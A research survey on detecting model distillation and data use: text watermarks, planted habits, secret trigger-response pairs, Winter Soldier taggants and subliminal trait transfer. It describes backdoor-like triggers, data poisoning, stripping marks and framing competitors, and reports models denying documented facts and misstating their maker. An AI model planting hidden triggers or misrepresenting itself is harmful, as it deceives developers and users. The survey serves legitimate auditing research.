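Rewriting a teacher model's answers before training weakens the trace because the watermark depends on exact sequences of tokens, which rewriting changes. Pan and colleagues found that rewriting can make the trace undetectable in the student model's answers. They conclude that providers can't rely on current watermarks to detect distillation by a determined developer.

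Chang and colleagues reply that a mark can still be present in a student's weights when it is unreadable in the student's answers. In a supplementary experiment with rewritten traces, the mark could still be detected by testing the weights after it was no longer detectable in the answers. Sander and colleagues (2024) had made the related argument that a weaker watermark leaves a weaker trace, but an auditor may still find it by scoring more text. They didn't test rewriting, but when they fine-tuned a marked student a second time on human-written text, the p-value rose from about 10^-15 to 10^-8, which would still be strong evidence.

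Both replies rely on more than the student's answers. This is not a problem if the developer has released the model's weights, but for a closed model the provider would need the developer's cooperation or a court order. A negative result from answers alone is therefore weak evidence that no distillation took place.

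## Harmless behaviours planted for a model to inherit

A behavioural marker is a harmless habit planted in a teacher model so that students trained on its answers will inherit it. Rewriting the answers before training can weaken a text watermark, which depends on exact sequences of tokens, but a habit should be harder to remove this way. For example, if the teacher ends its answers with a question, a faithful paraphrase will too, and a student trained on the paraphrases could still learn to ask.

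### Why a habit can last where wording doesn't

The difference matters most in reinforcement learning, where training makes the model's own high-scoring answers more probable. If a prompt includes a document containing a random string, the model reads the string but doesn't normally repeat it in its answers, so no update makes it more probable. A habit is part of the answers themselves. If answers with the habit score slightly higher over hundreds of prompts, the updates all make the habit more probable, and the model also shows it on prompts it has never seen.

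Chen and colleagues tested both kinds of tracer in the same setting. They put strings of ten random tokens into documents and trained small models by reinforcement learning with those documents in the prompt. A test for the strings had an AUC of 0.54 and, at a false positive rate of 10%, detected 10% of the models, so it was no better than accusing models at random. A planted habit reached an AUC of 0.76. (Wording that the model itself writes and gets rewarded for can still stick, as the experiments on hallucinated statements found.)

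### Checking a promise not to train on private documents

Many providers say that they don't train on documents that business customers upload. A provider might still train on the customer's question, the model's answer and the customer's rating of it, and an outsider can't easily tell whether the document went in as well. Chen and colleagues designed their test for this case. The auditor opens ordinary accounts and does the following:

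1. Insert a marker near the start of a document, consisting of the words "Protocol Marker" and some random characters.
2. Ask a question about the document, and add an instruction to put a particular sequence after the first clause of the answer if the document contains the marker. The sequence can be a few emoji, a run of punctuation or a meaningless string of capitals such as ZXYPRKLMQST.
3. Rate the answers mainly on quality, but a little more favourably if the sequence appears and a little less if it doesn't. In the experiments, this changed the chance of a good rating by at most ten percentage points.
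4. After the provider releases a new model, take fresh documents and make a second copy of each with the marker in it. Ask the same ordinary question about both copies, without the instruction, and measure how probable the model makes the sequence at the same point in the answer.

The score is the average over all the pairs of

log p(sequence | document with marker) − log p(sequence | document without marker).

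A model's general tendency to use emoji affects both copies, so it cancels out. If the provider left the documents out of training, the model is unlikely to have learned to associate a marker in a document with the sequence, so the score should be near zero.

For each of two tasks, Chen and colleagues trained 100 models, 50 with the documents and 50 without. About 1% of the training examples carried the marker. For questions about documents, the test detected 67% of the models trained with the documents at a false positive rate of 10%, but with an interval from 33% to 77%. For summaries of meetings, it detected 60%, with an interval from 43% to 71%. Answer quality was practically the same with and without the planted examples.

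The trace is faint. On the first task, the marker raised the log-probability of the sequence by about 0.08, making it about 8% more probable. The reward model had learned a much stronger preference, but little of it reached the final model. Some violating models showed a clear trace and others showed none. Chen and colleagues report that the detection rate hardly changed when they tightened the false positive rate from 10% to 1%. That would be a large improvement, but 50 compliant models are too few to measure a rate of 1%.

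A 10% false positive rate is a serious problem when violations are rare. If one provider in 20 broke its promise and the detection rate was 67%, only about 26% of flagged providers would be guilty. At the lower end of the interval, the figure would be 15%. The 87% precision that Chen and colleagues give assumes that half of all providers are cheating.

A real auditor would also struggle to set the threshold, because in the experiment it came from the 50 compliant models, and an auditor has only the provider's one model. The auditor could instead draw the string of capitals at random and repeat the comparison with many strings that were never planted. The rank of the real string among them would give a p-value without any compliant models, although nobody has measured how often such a test would succeed.

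The other obstacle is the number of conversations an auditor would have to plant. Chen and colleagues cite reinforcement learning datasets of about 31,000 and 144,000 examples, 1% of which is roughly 300 to 1,400 rated conversations. One determined auditor could manage that. But the trace weakened when planted conversations made up 0.5% of the data, and it nearly vanished at 0.1%. If a provider trains on ten million rated conversations, even 0.5% would be 50,000, and the provider's filters might discard some of them.

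### A teacher that asks a question back

Yang and colleagues planted a habit that a provider could use to check whether a suspected competitor had trained on its model's answers. They gave the teacher, Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, a hidden instruction to answer in full and then add a question about the user's purpose or circumstances. Students trained on these answers picked up the habit. When the researchers asked one of them for 3 + 3, it gave the answer and then asked what project the calculation was for.

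Yang and colleagues prepared seven versions of the teacher's answers and trained three small base models on each, with three training runs per combination, for a total of 63 students. Each student learned from about 3,000 answers and then answered 561 new questions without the hidden instruction. Another language model judged whether each answer had the marker.

In two of the versions, only about a fifth of the teacher's answers had a marker. One of these used the same closing question. The other used a sentence of advice within the answer, such as "In practice, this works best when …", which contains no question at all. Three further versions repeated the unmarked and the two question versions with reworded user prompts. The table shows the percentage of answers with the marker in question:

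| Version of the teacher's answers | Teacher | Gemma 3 1B | OLMo 2 1B | Qwen3.5 0.8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No marker (closing questions) | 0.2 | 0.0 | 0.7 | 1.7 |
| Question after every answer | 90.9 | 80.9 | 73.6 | 41.1 |
| Same, with reworded prompts | 60.4 | 47.9 | 54.9 | 17.7 |
| Question after a fifth of answers | 17.9 | 15.5 | 32.0 | 16.0 |
| Same, with reworded prompts | 11.9 | 2.2 | 7.4 | 8.6 |
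| No marker (advice sentences) | 1.2 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.8 |
| Advice in a fifth of answers | 17.1 | 11.7 | 6.7 | 7.4 |

When the teacher was told to ask every time, the students asked at 88.9% (Gemma), 80.9% (OLMo) and 45.2% (Qwen) of the teacher's rate. When a fifth of the answers included the question, OLMo asked almost twice as often as its teacher, but Gemma and Qwen did not. Yang and colleagues have no firm explanation for OLMo's result. The habit is visible in the training text, unlike in subliminal learning, where a trait passes through unrelated data.

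The rows with reworded prompts come from a test in which Yang and colleagues reworded the users' questions and put them to the teacher again. The teacher then omitted the marker about a third of the time. They didn't try the obvious attack, which is to reword the teacher's answers, so the idea that a habit survives such rewriting is plausible but untested. A developer who noticed the habit could remove most of it without paraphrasing, by deleting the last sentence of every answer that ends in a question mark. The advice sentence would be harder to remove, but it is also harder to recognise. On a balanced sample of answers, the judge agreed well with three human raters about both markers. At the low rate at which the advice actually occurs, the estimated agreement falls to 0.40, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

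The habit also has to be tolerable to the provider's customers. Twenty people, all lab members or invited guests, each had five ten-turn conversations with the teacher and rated them from 1 to 5. The plain version averaged 3.55, and the four marked versions averaged between 3.45 and 3.75. These results are mildly reassuring at best, because the equivalence test allowed a difference of up to a full point, which users would surely care about. The marked versions also included a question or advice in only 20% or 50% of turns, and nobody rated the version with a question after every answer, which produced the 88.9%.

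### How unusual does the habit have to be?

Marked students were easy to tell from unmarked ones in the experiment. Yang and colleagues trained 18 students on unmarked answers, and none showed either marker in more than 2.4% of its answers. All 27 students trained on marked answers to the original prompts showed their marker in at least 6%. But the 18 unmarked students all started as base models and learned from the same plain teacher. Even for models exactly like these, the false positive rate could be as high as about 15%, because only 18 were tested.

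A real suspect would be a finished assistant that its developer has trained to behave in certain ways. Commercial assistants often end with a question or an offer of further help, so an auditor who finds closing questions in 16% of a suspect's answers has learned very little. Asking the suspect more questions wouldn't help, because a sample of 561 answers already measures that rate to within about three percentage points. The auditor doesn't know how often an innocent developer's model would reach 16%, and can't find that out from the suspect.

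A habit's usefulness as a marker therefore depends on how much it varies among unmarked models. If every unmarked model showed the habit in 10% of answers, it would still be usable, because a rise to 25% would stand out. A habit that is absent from most unmarked models but common in a few could produce a false match, since the model being tested may be one of the few. The advice sentence may have this problem. The judge and the human raters agreed least about it on Qwen's answers, which Yang and colleagues attribute to similar phrases in Qwen's natural style.

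An auditor can deal with this by planting a habit that depends on a secret condition, then comparing how the suspect model behaves with and without that condition. Chen and colleagues use a marker in the document as the condition. A teacher could instead ask questions back only on subjects chosen with a secret key. If the suspect asks back more often on those subjects than on others, a general tendency to ask questions can't explain the difference. Yang and colleagues marked a fifth of the prompts, but those prompts couldn't serve as such a condition because they had nothing in common that a student could learn.

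Alternatively, the auditor can use several habits, each with two natural alternatives, and choose the preferred alternative for each at random. Seven habits give 128 combinations, so a model that wasn't trained on the data would match all seven choices with a probability of at most 0.8%. Twenty habits would lower this to about one in a million.

In reinforcement learning, a planted habit can't be too strange, because the model can be rewarded only for something it tries. Chen and colleagues found that a single rare symbol is so improbable that the model never writes it during training, while a familiar label like "VERIFIED:" leaves too weak a signal. The random capitals worked best because the model could produce them when instructed to but otherwise almost never would.

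### Marking only the scores

A teacher can also influence a student just by scoring its answers, without writing anything for it. Li and colleagues experimented with this kind of teacher and put the mark in its scores.

The teacher first gives an answer an honest score r₀ between 0 and 100. The score it returns is

r = r₀ + 5 × e × c × φ,

cut off at 0 and 100. Each prompt is assigned one habit in advance, such as the choice between double and single quotation marks in code. The value of φ is +1 if the answer uses double quotation marks and −1 if it uses single ones. The secret code c is +1 if the teacher's owner decided to favour double quotation marks and −1 otherwise. The gate e is 1 if the honest score is at least 60 and the habit is recognisable, and 0 if not, so poor answers gain nothing from it. With c = +1, an answer worth 80 gets 85 with double quotation marks and 75 with single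 ones. Two answers can change places only if their honest scores are within ten points of each other.

Five points can have a large effect on training because the algorithm scales scores within each group of answers. The student writes 16 answers to each prompt, and the algorithm subtracts the group's average score from each score and divides by the group's standard deviation. Suppose that all 16 answers deserve a score of 80 and half use double quotation marks. The returned scores are 85 and 75, with an average of 80 and a standard deviation of 5, so they become +1 and −1 after scaling. The entire training signal then comes from the quotation marks. If the honest scores had a standard deviation of 20, the same five points would shift each scaled score by only about 0.24. The five points therefore affect training most when the answers are about equally good, which is when favouring one quotation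 style does the least harm.

Li and colleagues used four habits at a time. For two small students, these were quotation marks, "for" or "while" loops, "Therefore" or "So" in the closing paragraph, and two ways of writing a condition in a program. For a larger student, Qwen3-30B-A3B, they were ways of solving problems, such as geometry with or without coordinates. Training on a single habit raised agreement with the code by 6 to 65 percentage points. Training on all four together raised it by 7.6 to 15.4 points in nine combinations of student and teacher. Accuracy in those nine combinations was 0.4 to 1.1 points higher than with unmarked scores.

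To audit a suspect model, the teacher's owner asks it up to 500 new questions for each habit. A correct answer counts +1 if it follows the code and −1 if it does the opposite, and every other answer counts 0. The owner averages these values and ranks the result among those of the 100 reference models described earlier. This test detected all eight marked models and flagged none of the 40 unmarked ones from other families. Even with only about 400 questions in total, the weakest marked model still scored higher than every reference model.

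The paper is less convincing when it argues that the signal is specific to the particular code. Li and colleagues rescored the marked models' answers with other codes and found that the average score fell to zero when two of the four signs were flipped and became negative when all four were. But the score is a sum with one part for each habit, so the averages must follow this pattern whatever the students learned, even if they learned only one of the four habits. Codes with a single flipped sign average half the original scores, or about 3.3 to 4.2, well above the thresholds of 1.15 and 1.50. A model marked by one owner could therefore test positive for another owner whose code differs in one sign. Li and colleagues avoid this by requiring any two owners' codes to differ in at least two signs, which allows only eight owners.

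The marks mostly survived ordinary fine-tuning. After 1,024 steps, the effect of a single habit on the Llama student fell from 43.6 to 39.2 points on one set of maths problems, and the larger student's problem-solving habits hardly changed. Li and colleagues weakened the marks much more by rewarding the opposite side of each habit for 2,048 steps, which reduced the effect in the larger student from about 15 points to 1.8. Fine-tuning without any marked scores, on prompts that bring up all four habits equally often, left about half of the effect. A developer would have to know the habits to use either method precisely.

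### Secret answers to secret prompts

Unlike a habit that appears in ordinary answers, a response that appears only after a secret prompt doesn't have to compete with what the model would have done anyway.

In *Protecting Language Models Against Unauthorized Distillation through Trace Rewriting* (2026), Ma, Yeoh and colleagues had a second model rewrite a teacher model's solutions to school maths problems and insert the equation "x137 = 666" in a tenth of them. To test whether a student model trained on these solutions, an auditor enters "x137 =" and checks whether the model continues with 666. With five queries, this test detected the mark in 100% of trials on a Llama model with eight billion parameters, 98% on a small Qwen model and 55% on a Llama model with three billion. With 20 queries, the rate was at least 99% for all three. The only false alarms were on the larger Llama model with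 20 queries, where 2% of trials flagged a version that hadn't trained on the teacher's solutions.

These rates measure how often the result changes when the auditor repeats the queries, not how often the test would flag an unrelated company's model. The choice of 666 makes the second rate harder to judge, because the number is famous and a model might produce it anyway. A random nine-digit number would be much better evidence. If an unrelated model made one guess per answer, the chance that any of 20 answers matched it would be at most 20 in a billion.

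Ma and colleagues also tried meaningful prompts. With one, the student learns to name "Canada Goose" as its teacher, and with another it learns to answer "Yes" when asked whether it was distilled from watermarked outputs. Both worked on most students, but "Yes" is a poor choice because any model might give that answer.

The mark remained detectable after Ma and colleagues deleted the three tokens on either side of every equals sign, and also after they paraphrased the solutions. Both treatments made the students worse at maths. They conclude that a developer can't remove the mark without losing what it wanted from the teacher. That holds for a developer who doesn't know what to look for. But a developer who counted repeated phrases would soon find the same odd equation in a tenth of the solutions, and could delete only that equation.

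A developer can't find the response by searching the data if it isn't there. Bouaziz, Usunier and colleagues (2025), in *Winter Soldier*, applied the idea behind *Data Taggants* to text. The owner draws a secret prompt of 256 random tokens and a short secret response, and publishes neither. As with the images, the owner uses a model of their own to find other data, here text, that would change the weights in nearly the same direction as the secret pair. That text goes into the dataset. A developer's model that trains on it moves towards the secret response without ever seeing the pair. (The published example does contain fragments of the secret, such as "fulfil" and "Walter", so it is the full sequence that is absent.)

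The test needs the model's 20 most probable tokens at each step. The auditor enters the secret prompt, checks whether the first token of the response is among those 20, adds the correct token and repeats this for the next one. The vocabulary has 49,136 tokens and the owner drew each response token at random, so for a model that didn't train on the data, the probability that the correct token is among the 20 is 20/49,136, or about one in 2,500. The main experiment used four secrets with five response tokens each. The probability of at least one hit by chance across these 20 response tokens is about 0.8%, and the probability of at least two is about three in 100,000. A model with 1.4 billion parameters, trained from scratch on ten billion tokens, gave a p-value of about 10^-55. The test's false-positive rate follows from the owner's random draw, so it holds for any model that didn't train on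 the data.

Bouaziz and colleagues marked less than 0.005% of the training tokens and found no significant difference between marked and unmarked models on seven common benchmarks. The marked model gave the secret response only to the secret prompt, not to ordinary text or other random tokens.

To use this method, however, the owner has to know the developer's tokenizer and train a language model to prepare the text. The marked passages are gibberish, and an off-the-shelf quality filter labelled all of them low quality, so a developer who cleans web text in the usual way would probably discard them. Planting the secret pair openly also left a stronger trace. The indirect method is worth using only against a developer who searches for such pairs or stops the model from reciting its training data, and a developer that careful is likely to filter out gibberish too.

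### Comparing the tests

| Study | What the auditor must see | Share of data marked | False alarms | Detection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues | Token probabilities | 1% of examples | 10% by design, set on 50 models | 60% to 67% |
| Yang and colleagues | Answers | A fifth or nearly all of the answers | None among 18 similar models | All 27 students above every unmarked one |
| Li and colleagues | Answers | All scores for good answers with a recognisable habit | None among 40 models | 8 of 8 |
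| Ma and colleagues | Answers | 10% of solutions | 0% to 2% of repeated trials | 99% to 100% with 20 queries |
| Bouaziz and colleagues | The 20 most probable tokens | Under 0.005% of tokens | Calculated from a random draw | p-value of about 10^-55 |

The detection rates can't be compared directly, because the mark was much harder to get into the model in some studies than in others. Chen and colleagues had to get theirs through a customer's ratings and a reward model, with 1% of the examples, whereas Yang and colleagues' student models copied the teacher's sentences directly. The false alarm rates are easier to compare. Only Bouaziz and colleagues have an error rate that applies to a stranger's model. The others measured theirs on models they trained or chose themselves, so in a dispute the other side could object that its own model is different.

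For a provider that wants to mark its answers, a secret prompt with a random number as the response gives the best evidence and needs the least access. Everyday habits give weaker evidence but are harder to filter, since they look like ordinary style. In reinforcement learning, an auditor who can't change the answers has to work through the ratings or scores, and only habits have been shown to pass to the model that way.

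The side effects also fall on different people. When a tenth of the solutions contain a secret equation, the teacher's paying customers see something slightly odd. A closing question affects those customers and then the users of every student that inherits it. The mark in the scores has almost no side effects, because each habit is a choice between two things the student would have done anyway.

### Can a secret trigger be harmless?

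A secret prompt that triggers a planted response works like a backdoor, so it is harmless only if the response would do no harm even if everyone knew the prompt.

The string of capitals that Chen and colleagues planted passes this test easily. Someone who discovered the marker could put it in a document and make a meaningless string 8% more probable, which nobody would notice. The random tokens in *Winter Soldier* also pass. A stranger who learned the secret prompt could use it to make the model produce nonsense, but they could already do that by asking for nonsense.

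Responses that have a meaning can cause problems. If a model is trained to name a Canada goose as its teacher, its answer is false, though few users would believe it. Training a model to answer "Yes" when asked whether it was distilled from watermarked outputs is worse, because users and journalists may well ask that question, and the answer accuses the model's developer and sounds like a confession. Even "x137 = 666" could spoil a calculation in a program with a variable called x137.

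Even a harmless planted behaviour can lead to a false accusation. Once the owner reveals the trigger in a dispute, anyone can copy it into public text, and later models may respond to it without having trained on the owner's data. Someone who learned the trigger earlier could plant it to frame a competitor. The owner should therefore use each trigger in public only once and keep others in reserve.

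Bouaziz and colleagues planted only harmless responses, but they acknowledge that the same technique could plant harmful ones. As with invented facts, a developer can't tell from the data whether a planted response is harmless, and has good reason to remove both kinds. Owners who want their triggers to count as harmless can at least deposit a description of the trigger and response with a third party before publishing the data, so that a judge can later confirm what the trigger does.

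## Traits passed on through data that never mentions them

A developer who reads a teacher model's answers may notice a planted habit and delete it. Cloud, Le and colleagues (2025), in *Subliminal Learning*, found that a teacher can also pass on a trait through data with no visible sign of it. *Nature* published the work in 2026.

In the main experiment, researchers give a teacher model a hidden instruction saying that it loves owls, then have it continue lists of numbers such as "285, 574, 384". They discard any output that contains anything other than numbers in the required format, and fine-tune a student on the rest. The student starts out as the same model as the teacher but never sees the instruction. When the researchers ask for its favourite animal in many wordings, it names the owl much more often than it did before fine-tuning.

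Training on any list of numbers might change a model's favourite animal, so Cloud and colleagues also trained a student on numbers that the same model produced without the instruction. The first student preferred owls more strongly than this one or the original model did. The effect also occurred with other animals, with trees, and when the teacher wrote code or worked through maths problems. Harmful tendencies also passed from teacher to student, even after the researchers removed numbers with bad associations, such as 666. Neither the researchers nor the language models they asked could reliably find the traits in the data.

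The size of the effect varies widely with how the student model is trained. In *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning*, Feng, Springer and colleagues (2026) trained students on 25,800 number lists from a teacher model with a preference for cats. One student then named the cat as its favourite animal 87% of the time, while another, trained differently, did so only 3% of the time.

### Why unrelated data can carry a trait

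Cloud and colleagues prove that if a student and teacher model start from the same weights, one sufficiently small training step on any output of the teacher moves the student's weights towards the teacher's, whatever the output is about.

This happens because a model uses the same weights for everything. A change that makes it favor owls also slightly changes the probabilities it gives to numbers. When a student is trained to imitate those numbers, the easiest way to match the small differences is to change its weights the way the teacher's changed.

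Chen, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Why Subliminal Learning Needs So Much Data*, analyze a simple case in which the teacher is the student with a small vector Δ added to its activations, the numbers a model computes while processing text. On average, the first training step is roughly proportional to FΔ, where F is the Fisher information, a matrix that measures how strongly a change in each direction affects the predicted numbers. The dot product of Δ and FΔ is never negative, so the step can't lead away from the teacher. But it may point mostly in other directions, and the theorem doesn't imply that a preference for owls will show up in the student's answers.

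A love of owls would change the number probabilities differently in a model with different starting weights. Cloud and colleagues found that numbers from a teacher based on GPT-4.1 nano passed traits to a student based on the same model but not to one based on Qwen2.5. GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o did pass traits to each other, probably because OpenAI had trained both from the same earlier version.

*Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (Blank, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026) proposes how the preference gets into the answers. The instruction to love cats shifts the teacher's activations in roughly one direction, and the student learns a similar shift. When the researchers removed this direction from the teacher's activations while it wrote the numbers, the student picked up almost none of the preference. The student did pick it up when they dropped the instruction and added the direction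 to the teacher's activations instead.

This also helps to explain why the students didn't pick up preferences for raccoons, rabbits, giraffes and frogs. For these animals, adding the direction to the model couldn't change its favourite animal either.

The account is incomplete, since resetting the learned direction in the student removed only somewhat more than half of the behaviour. *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (Hadley and Gultepe, 2026) reports no such direction in students whose teachers had received an instruction, although it used different models and derived the direction from prompts such as "Tell me about cats". It also reports that adding random noise to the shared starting weights made the transfer 1.9 times stronger in a Gemma model and 1.3 times stronger in a Llama model. This suggests that the link between an animal and certain numbers depends largely on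 chance features of the weights and has little to do with what the numbers mean.

### How much depends on the training

The student that named the cat 87% of the time learned through a low-rank adapter of rank 1, a small set of added weights that could change each part of the model in only one direction. The researchers updated all the weights of the student that named it 3% of the time.

Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) concluded in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* that subliminal learning is a by-product of adapters, strongest at intermediate ranks and absent without adapters. When Feng and colleagues tuned the learning rate separately for each rank, the peak disappeared and the transfer fell steadily from rank 1 to rank 256. Penalising large changes to the weights also strengthened the transfer, so adapters seem to matter because they limit the update. Updating all the weights can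 also pass on a preference, but it takes orders of magnitude more data.

Test results also depend on the wording around the question. Nief and colleagues trained a student on numbers generated by a wolf-loving teacher, using Qwen's standard system prompt, the text that sets the model's identity. The student mentioned a wolf in 50.4% of its answers when tested with the same system prompt, but in only 12.9% with an empty one, compared with 8.9% before training. An outside auditor wouldn't know which system prompt the developer had used in training.

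A model picks up less of its teacher's trait from repeated training on a small dataset than from training once on a large one. In *Distillation for Incrimination and Distillation for Capabilities* (2026), training once on 16,000 examples gave a 34% preference for the teacher's favourite animal, while training 16 times on 1,000 of them gave 2%, with the same performance in maths. A developer could therefore suppress the trait without knowing what it was, and keep the maths ability it wanted.

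Chen, Ding and colleagues attribute the need for so much data to randomness in the teacher's outputs. Each number in a list is a single random draw from the teacher's probabilities, so it reveals little about them. In their simplified setting, a student given the full probabilities recovered the teacher's vector almost exactly from a few hundred lists, while one given only the numbers still fell well short after tens of thousands.

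*Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (2026) also used full probabilities. Its students wrote their own continuations and learned from the teacher's probabilities for each token. After about 5,000 continuations, every student gave the teacher's animal a higher probability than a comparison student did. An outsider who copies a commercial model's answers usually gets only the text, which is the harder case.

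### Could such a preference be a tracer?

An inherited preference like a fondness for owls could work as a tracer because it is harmless and content filters miss it. But this is only a proposal, and no known study measures how reliably such a preference identifies models trained on a teacher's outputs. *Antidistillation Fingerprinting* (2026) aims to detect such training with a favoured-word watermark instead.

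The main obstacle is that the teacher and student models need the same starting weights. A competitor that pretrains its own model could train on millions of the teacher's answers without picking up the preference, so a missing preference is almost no evidence that the competitor didn't use them. The method might work if both companies build on the same open model.

A positive result is also hard to interpret, because the student may end up preferring something other than what its teacher preferred. In *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning*, Zhao and Zhong (2026) gave each teacher a preference for one of 30 colours, cities or animals and measured how much the students' probabilities rose for all 30. In 678 of 900 cases, another option gained more than the one the teacher preferred. For instance, a teacher that preferred emerald could raise the student's probability of green more than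 that of emerald.

A provider could draw one colour, one city and one animal at random and accuse a developer only if its model ranks each of them first in its category. With 27,000 combinations, the false positive rate would be below one in 25,000. But the planted option gained more than any other in only about a quarter of Zhao and Zhong's cases. If the three traits passed on independently at that rate, the test would catch about 1.5% of the student models trained on the provider's data. Adding up the three ranks would discard less information, though nobody has measured how well that would work.

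The random draw is essential because a preference can arise without a teacher. Long and Paulo (2026), in *Instilling Behavior by Not Training on Specific Random Numbers*, started with uniformly random numbers and estimated which of them would push a model towards or away from naming a chosen animal. They changed which animal the model named as its favourite by leaving some numbers out of the training signal. An auditor therefore learns very little from the fact that a suspect model names elephants as its favourite.

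### Preferences that cross between different models

In a related set-up called phantom transfer, the teacher has a preference, such as one for the United Kingdom, and answers ordinary instructions instead of continuing lists of numbers. A second model, told what to look for, removes answers that hint at the preference. Feng and colleagues report that the preference can still pass to students with a different base model, and that people and language models can often identify it from the remaining answers. The student is probably learning from faint hints that mean much the same to every model, whereas the owl-loving teacher's numbers carry information only for closely related models.

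*Open distillation of hereditary traits* (Conmy, 2026) describes a trait that passed from one model to another without anyone planting it. A Qwen model actively denied about 44% of the documented facts in a test on subjects that are politically sensitive in China. Conmy had it answer 20,000 general prompts and trained a small Llama model on the answers. A filter found only four answers that touched on sensitive Chinese subjects. With those removed, the Llama student still denied about 35% of the facts, compared with about 1% before training. Answers about politics in general may have passed on the trait.

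A tracer of this kind could reach a competitor's model, but it would be less secret, since a careful reader might find the hints. It would also be hard for a provider to call the tracer harmless if the trait were political.

### Tracing a laboratory's own models

The number-list version works best within a single laboratory, which often trains several models from the same starting weights and can see their full output probabilities. The laboratory could give one internal model a harmless preference, then test later models for it to learn whether the first model's outputs had entered their training data. A negative result would be informative only if the laboratory had first checked that its training recipe passes the preference on.

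A laboratory may also want to find an inherited trait that it doesn't know about. Egan, Gilligan-Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Defence Against the Dark Arts of Distillation*, have one teacher produce several datasets on different tasks and fine-tune the same base model separately on each. This gives one change in the weights per dataset. The useful skills differ from task to task, while the trait should appear about equally in every change. They compute

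û ∝ S⁻¹Δ̄,

where Δ̄ is the average change and S measures how much the changes vary in each direction. Multiplying by S⁻¹ shrinks the directions on which the datasets disagree, so what remains should point mainly at the trait. When the researchers exaggerated this direction in a model, it began to mention the teacher's favourite animal in answers about other things. The formula always returns some direction, even if there is no trait, so the laboratory has to look at the exaggerated answers before drawing a conclusion.

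Google DeepMind's *Why do naive SFT filters for safety properties fail* comes closest to such tracing in practice. Gemini 3 Flash's outputs sometimes expressed doubt that the year was 2026. The researchers fine-tuned its base model on answers to 10,000 prompts from the open Olmo project, varying only which model wrote the answers. The doubt appeared when Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote them, but not when other companies' models did.

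They then looked at the 734 prompts with an answer that mentioned a date. Replacing Gemini's answers with those from Olmo's data removed the doubt, but deleting the prompts had almost no effect. A laboratory that looked for the source only by deleting data would have missed it. The researchers count this as evidence against subliminal learning in the strict sense, because the two Gemini models had different starting weights.

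### Models that give another developer's name

Nobody planted Gemini's doubt about the date, and outsiders can see unplanned traces too. The best known is a model's claim that another company made it. In *Just Ask* (2026), 11 of 41 models made such a claim. Five named OpenAI, four named DeepSeek and four named Anthropic, and some named more than one. *STEMMA* (2026) found that models that misstated their maker mostly named Anthropic, OpenAI or Google.

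Training on another model's answers can cause this, since the answers may contain that model's name. In another of Conmy's experiments, a Qwen student trained on answers from Google's Gemma called itself Gemma.

Ordinary web text could have the same effect. People have posted vast numbers of chatbot conversations online, and news articles quote chatbots introducing themselves. A model trained on a web crawl learns what an AI assistant usually says when someone asks who made it, and the usual answer names a famous company. Unless the developer teaches the model its real name, it may repeat that answer even if nobody collected another model's outputs to train it. The most famous companies also have the models that competitors would most like to copy, so we would expect the same names under either explanation.

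A question can also change which model a language model says it is. *Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models* (2025) found that GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash were more easily confused about whether they were Claude than about whether they were each other. Reasoning models did much better, giving the right family name in 314 of 320 trials, but in one trial OpenAI's o4-mini said it was Claude Instant.

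A model that names itself correctly may still have been trained on another model's outputs, so a correct name proves as little as a wrong one. *Quantification of Large Language Model Distillation* (2025) treats identity mistakes as a sign of distillation, yet Phi-4, whose developers designed it to learn from GPT's outputs, did not get the highest score. The researchers suggest that its developers had cleaned up the data about identity. Conmy showed that a simple filter can do this. A student model had inherited its Gemma teacher's tendency to express despair when users kept telling it that it was wrong. After Conmy removed every answer containing names such as Gemma or Google and retrained the student, it stopped calling itself Gemma but expressed just as much despair.

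### Shared style

A model's writing style is harder to remove from data than its name. In *Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI author*, Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026) collected stories, news articles and opinion pieces by 34 models from 11 laboratories. They showed other models one text at a time and asked which laboratory's model had written it. Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 4 Argon each named the right laboratory for 98% of the texts from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. For the other eight laboratories, accuracy was at most 35%. The judges usually mistook texts by Moonshot's Kimi K3 for Claude's, and texts by Alibaba's Qwen3.8 models for GPT's.

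Desai and colleagues suggest that distillation may be the reason, and point to reports of it. The mistakes fit that explanation, but other explanations fit too. A judge that knows Claude's style well and barely knows Kimi's may name Claude whenever a text seems vaguely familiar. Kimi could also have picked up Claude's turns of phrase indirectly, as a model can pick up a watermark from public text. The 98% measures how well the judges recognise writers they know, and isn't a false positive rate for models never trained on Claude's answers.

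Very short answers can identify a model too. *Forty Questions* (2026) uses requests such as "Name a color". Most models give the same few popular answers, so the method relies on the unusual ones that a model keeps repeating, such as "petrichor" where others give "lavender". The method matched 92 of 96 online services to the model they claimed to offer, and one of the other four was running a substitute.

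*Forty Questions* also proposes that buyers use this method to check whether a vendor's model derives from another laboratory's. Two models that share many odd answers are more likely to be related than two that share only a common answer such as "blue". But as with any resemblance that nobody planted, the risk of a false match is hard to estimate.

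## From a detected trace to the route the data took

Suppose that the publisher with the numbered articles tests a new language model and gets a p-value of one in a million. The publisher might take this result to support any of four claims:

1. The model carries the mark.
2. The model trained on marked data.
3. The developer took that data from the publisher.
4. The developer knew whose data it was using.

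The p-value directly supports only the claim that the model carries the mark, because it measures how easily chance could have produced the result. The other claims depend on events outside the model, and a smaller p-value can't replace evidence about them. If half of all developers get the articles from the publisher's site and half from a public web archive, even a p-value of one in a trillion doesn't show which source this developer used.

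A developer can also train on marked data without knowing it. Claude Opus 4.5 reproduces the BIG-bench canary string even though Anthropic filters documents containing the string out of its training data.

### Answers from a live search

Many AI products search the web before they answer and put the pages they find into the model's prompt. A planted fact can therefore appear in an answer even if the model never trained on it.

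In October 2025, the discussion site Reddit sued Perplexity, which runs an AI "answer engine", and three companies that sell web-scraping services. Reddit suspected that they were copying its posts from Google's results pages to get around Reddit's barriers against scraping. According to Reddit's *Complaint* (2025), it tested this by creating a post that only Google's search engine could crawl, and within hours Perplexity's answer engine produced the post's contents. Reddit called the post a digital "marked bill" and concluded that Perplexity, its co-defendants or both must have scraped it from Google's results.

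The speed suggests live search, since no developer trains and releases a large model within hours of a post appearing. Perplexity (2026) describes its product as combining language models with live internet search, and Reddit's allegation about the post concerns the answer engine, not model training. The test post therefore traced the route the text took, but it does not show what any model learned.

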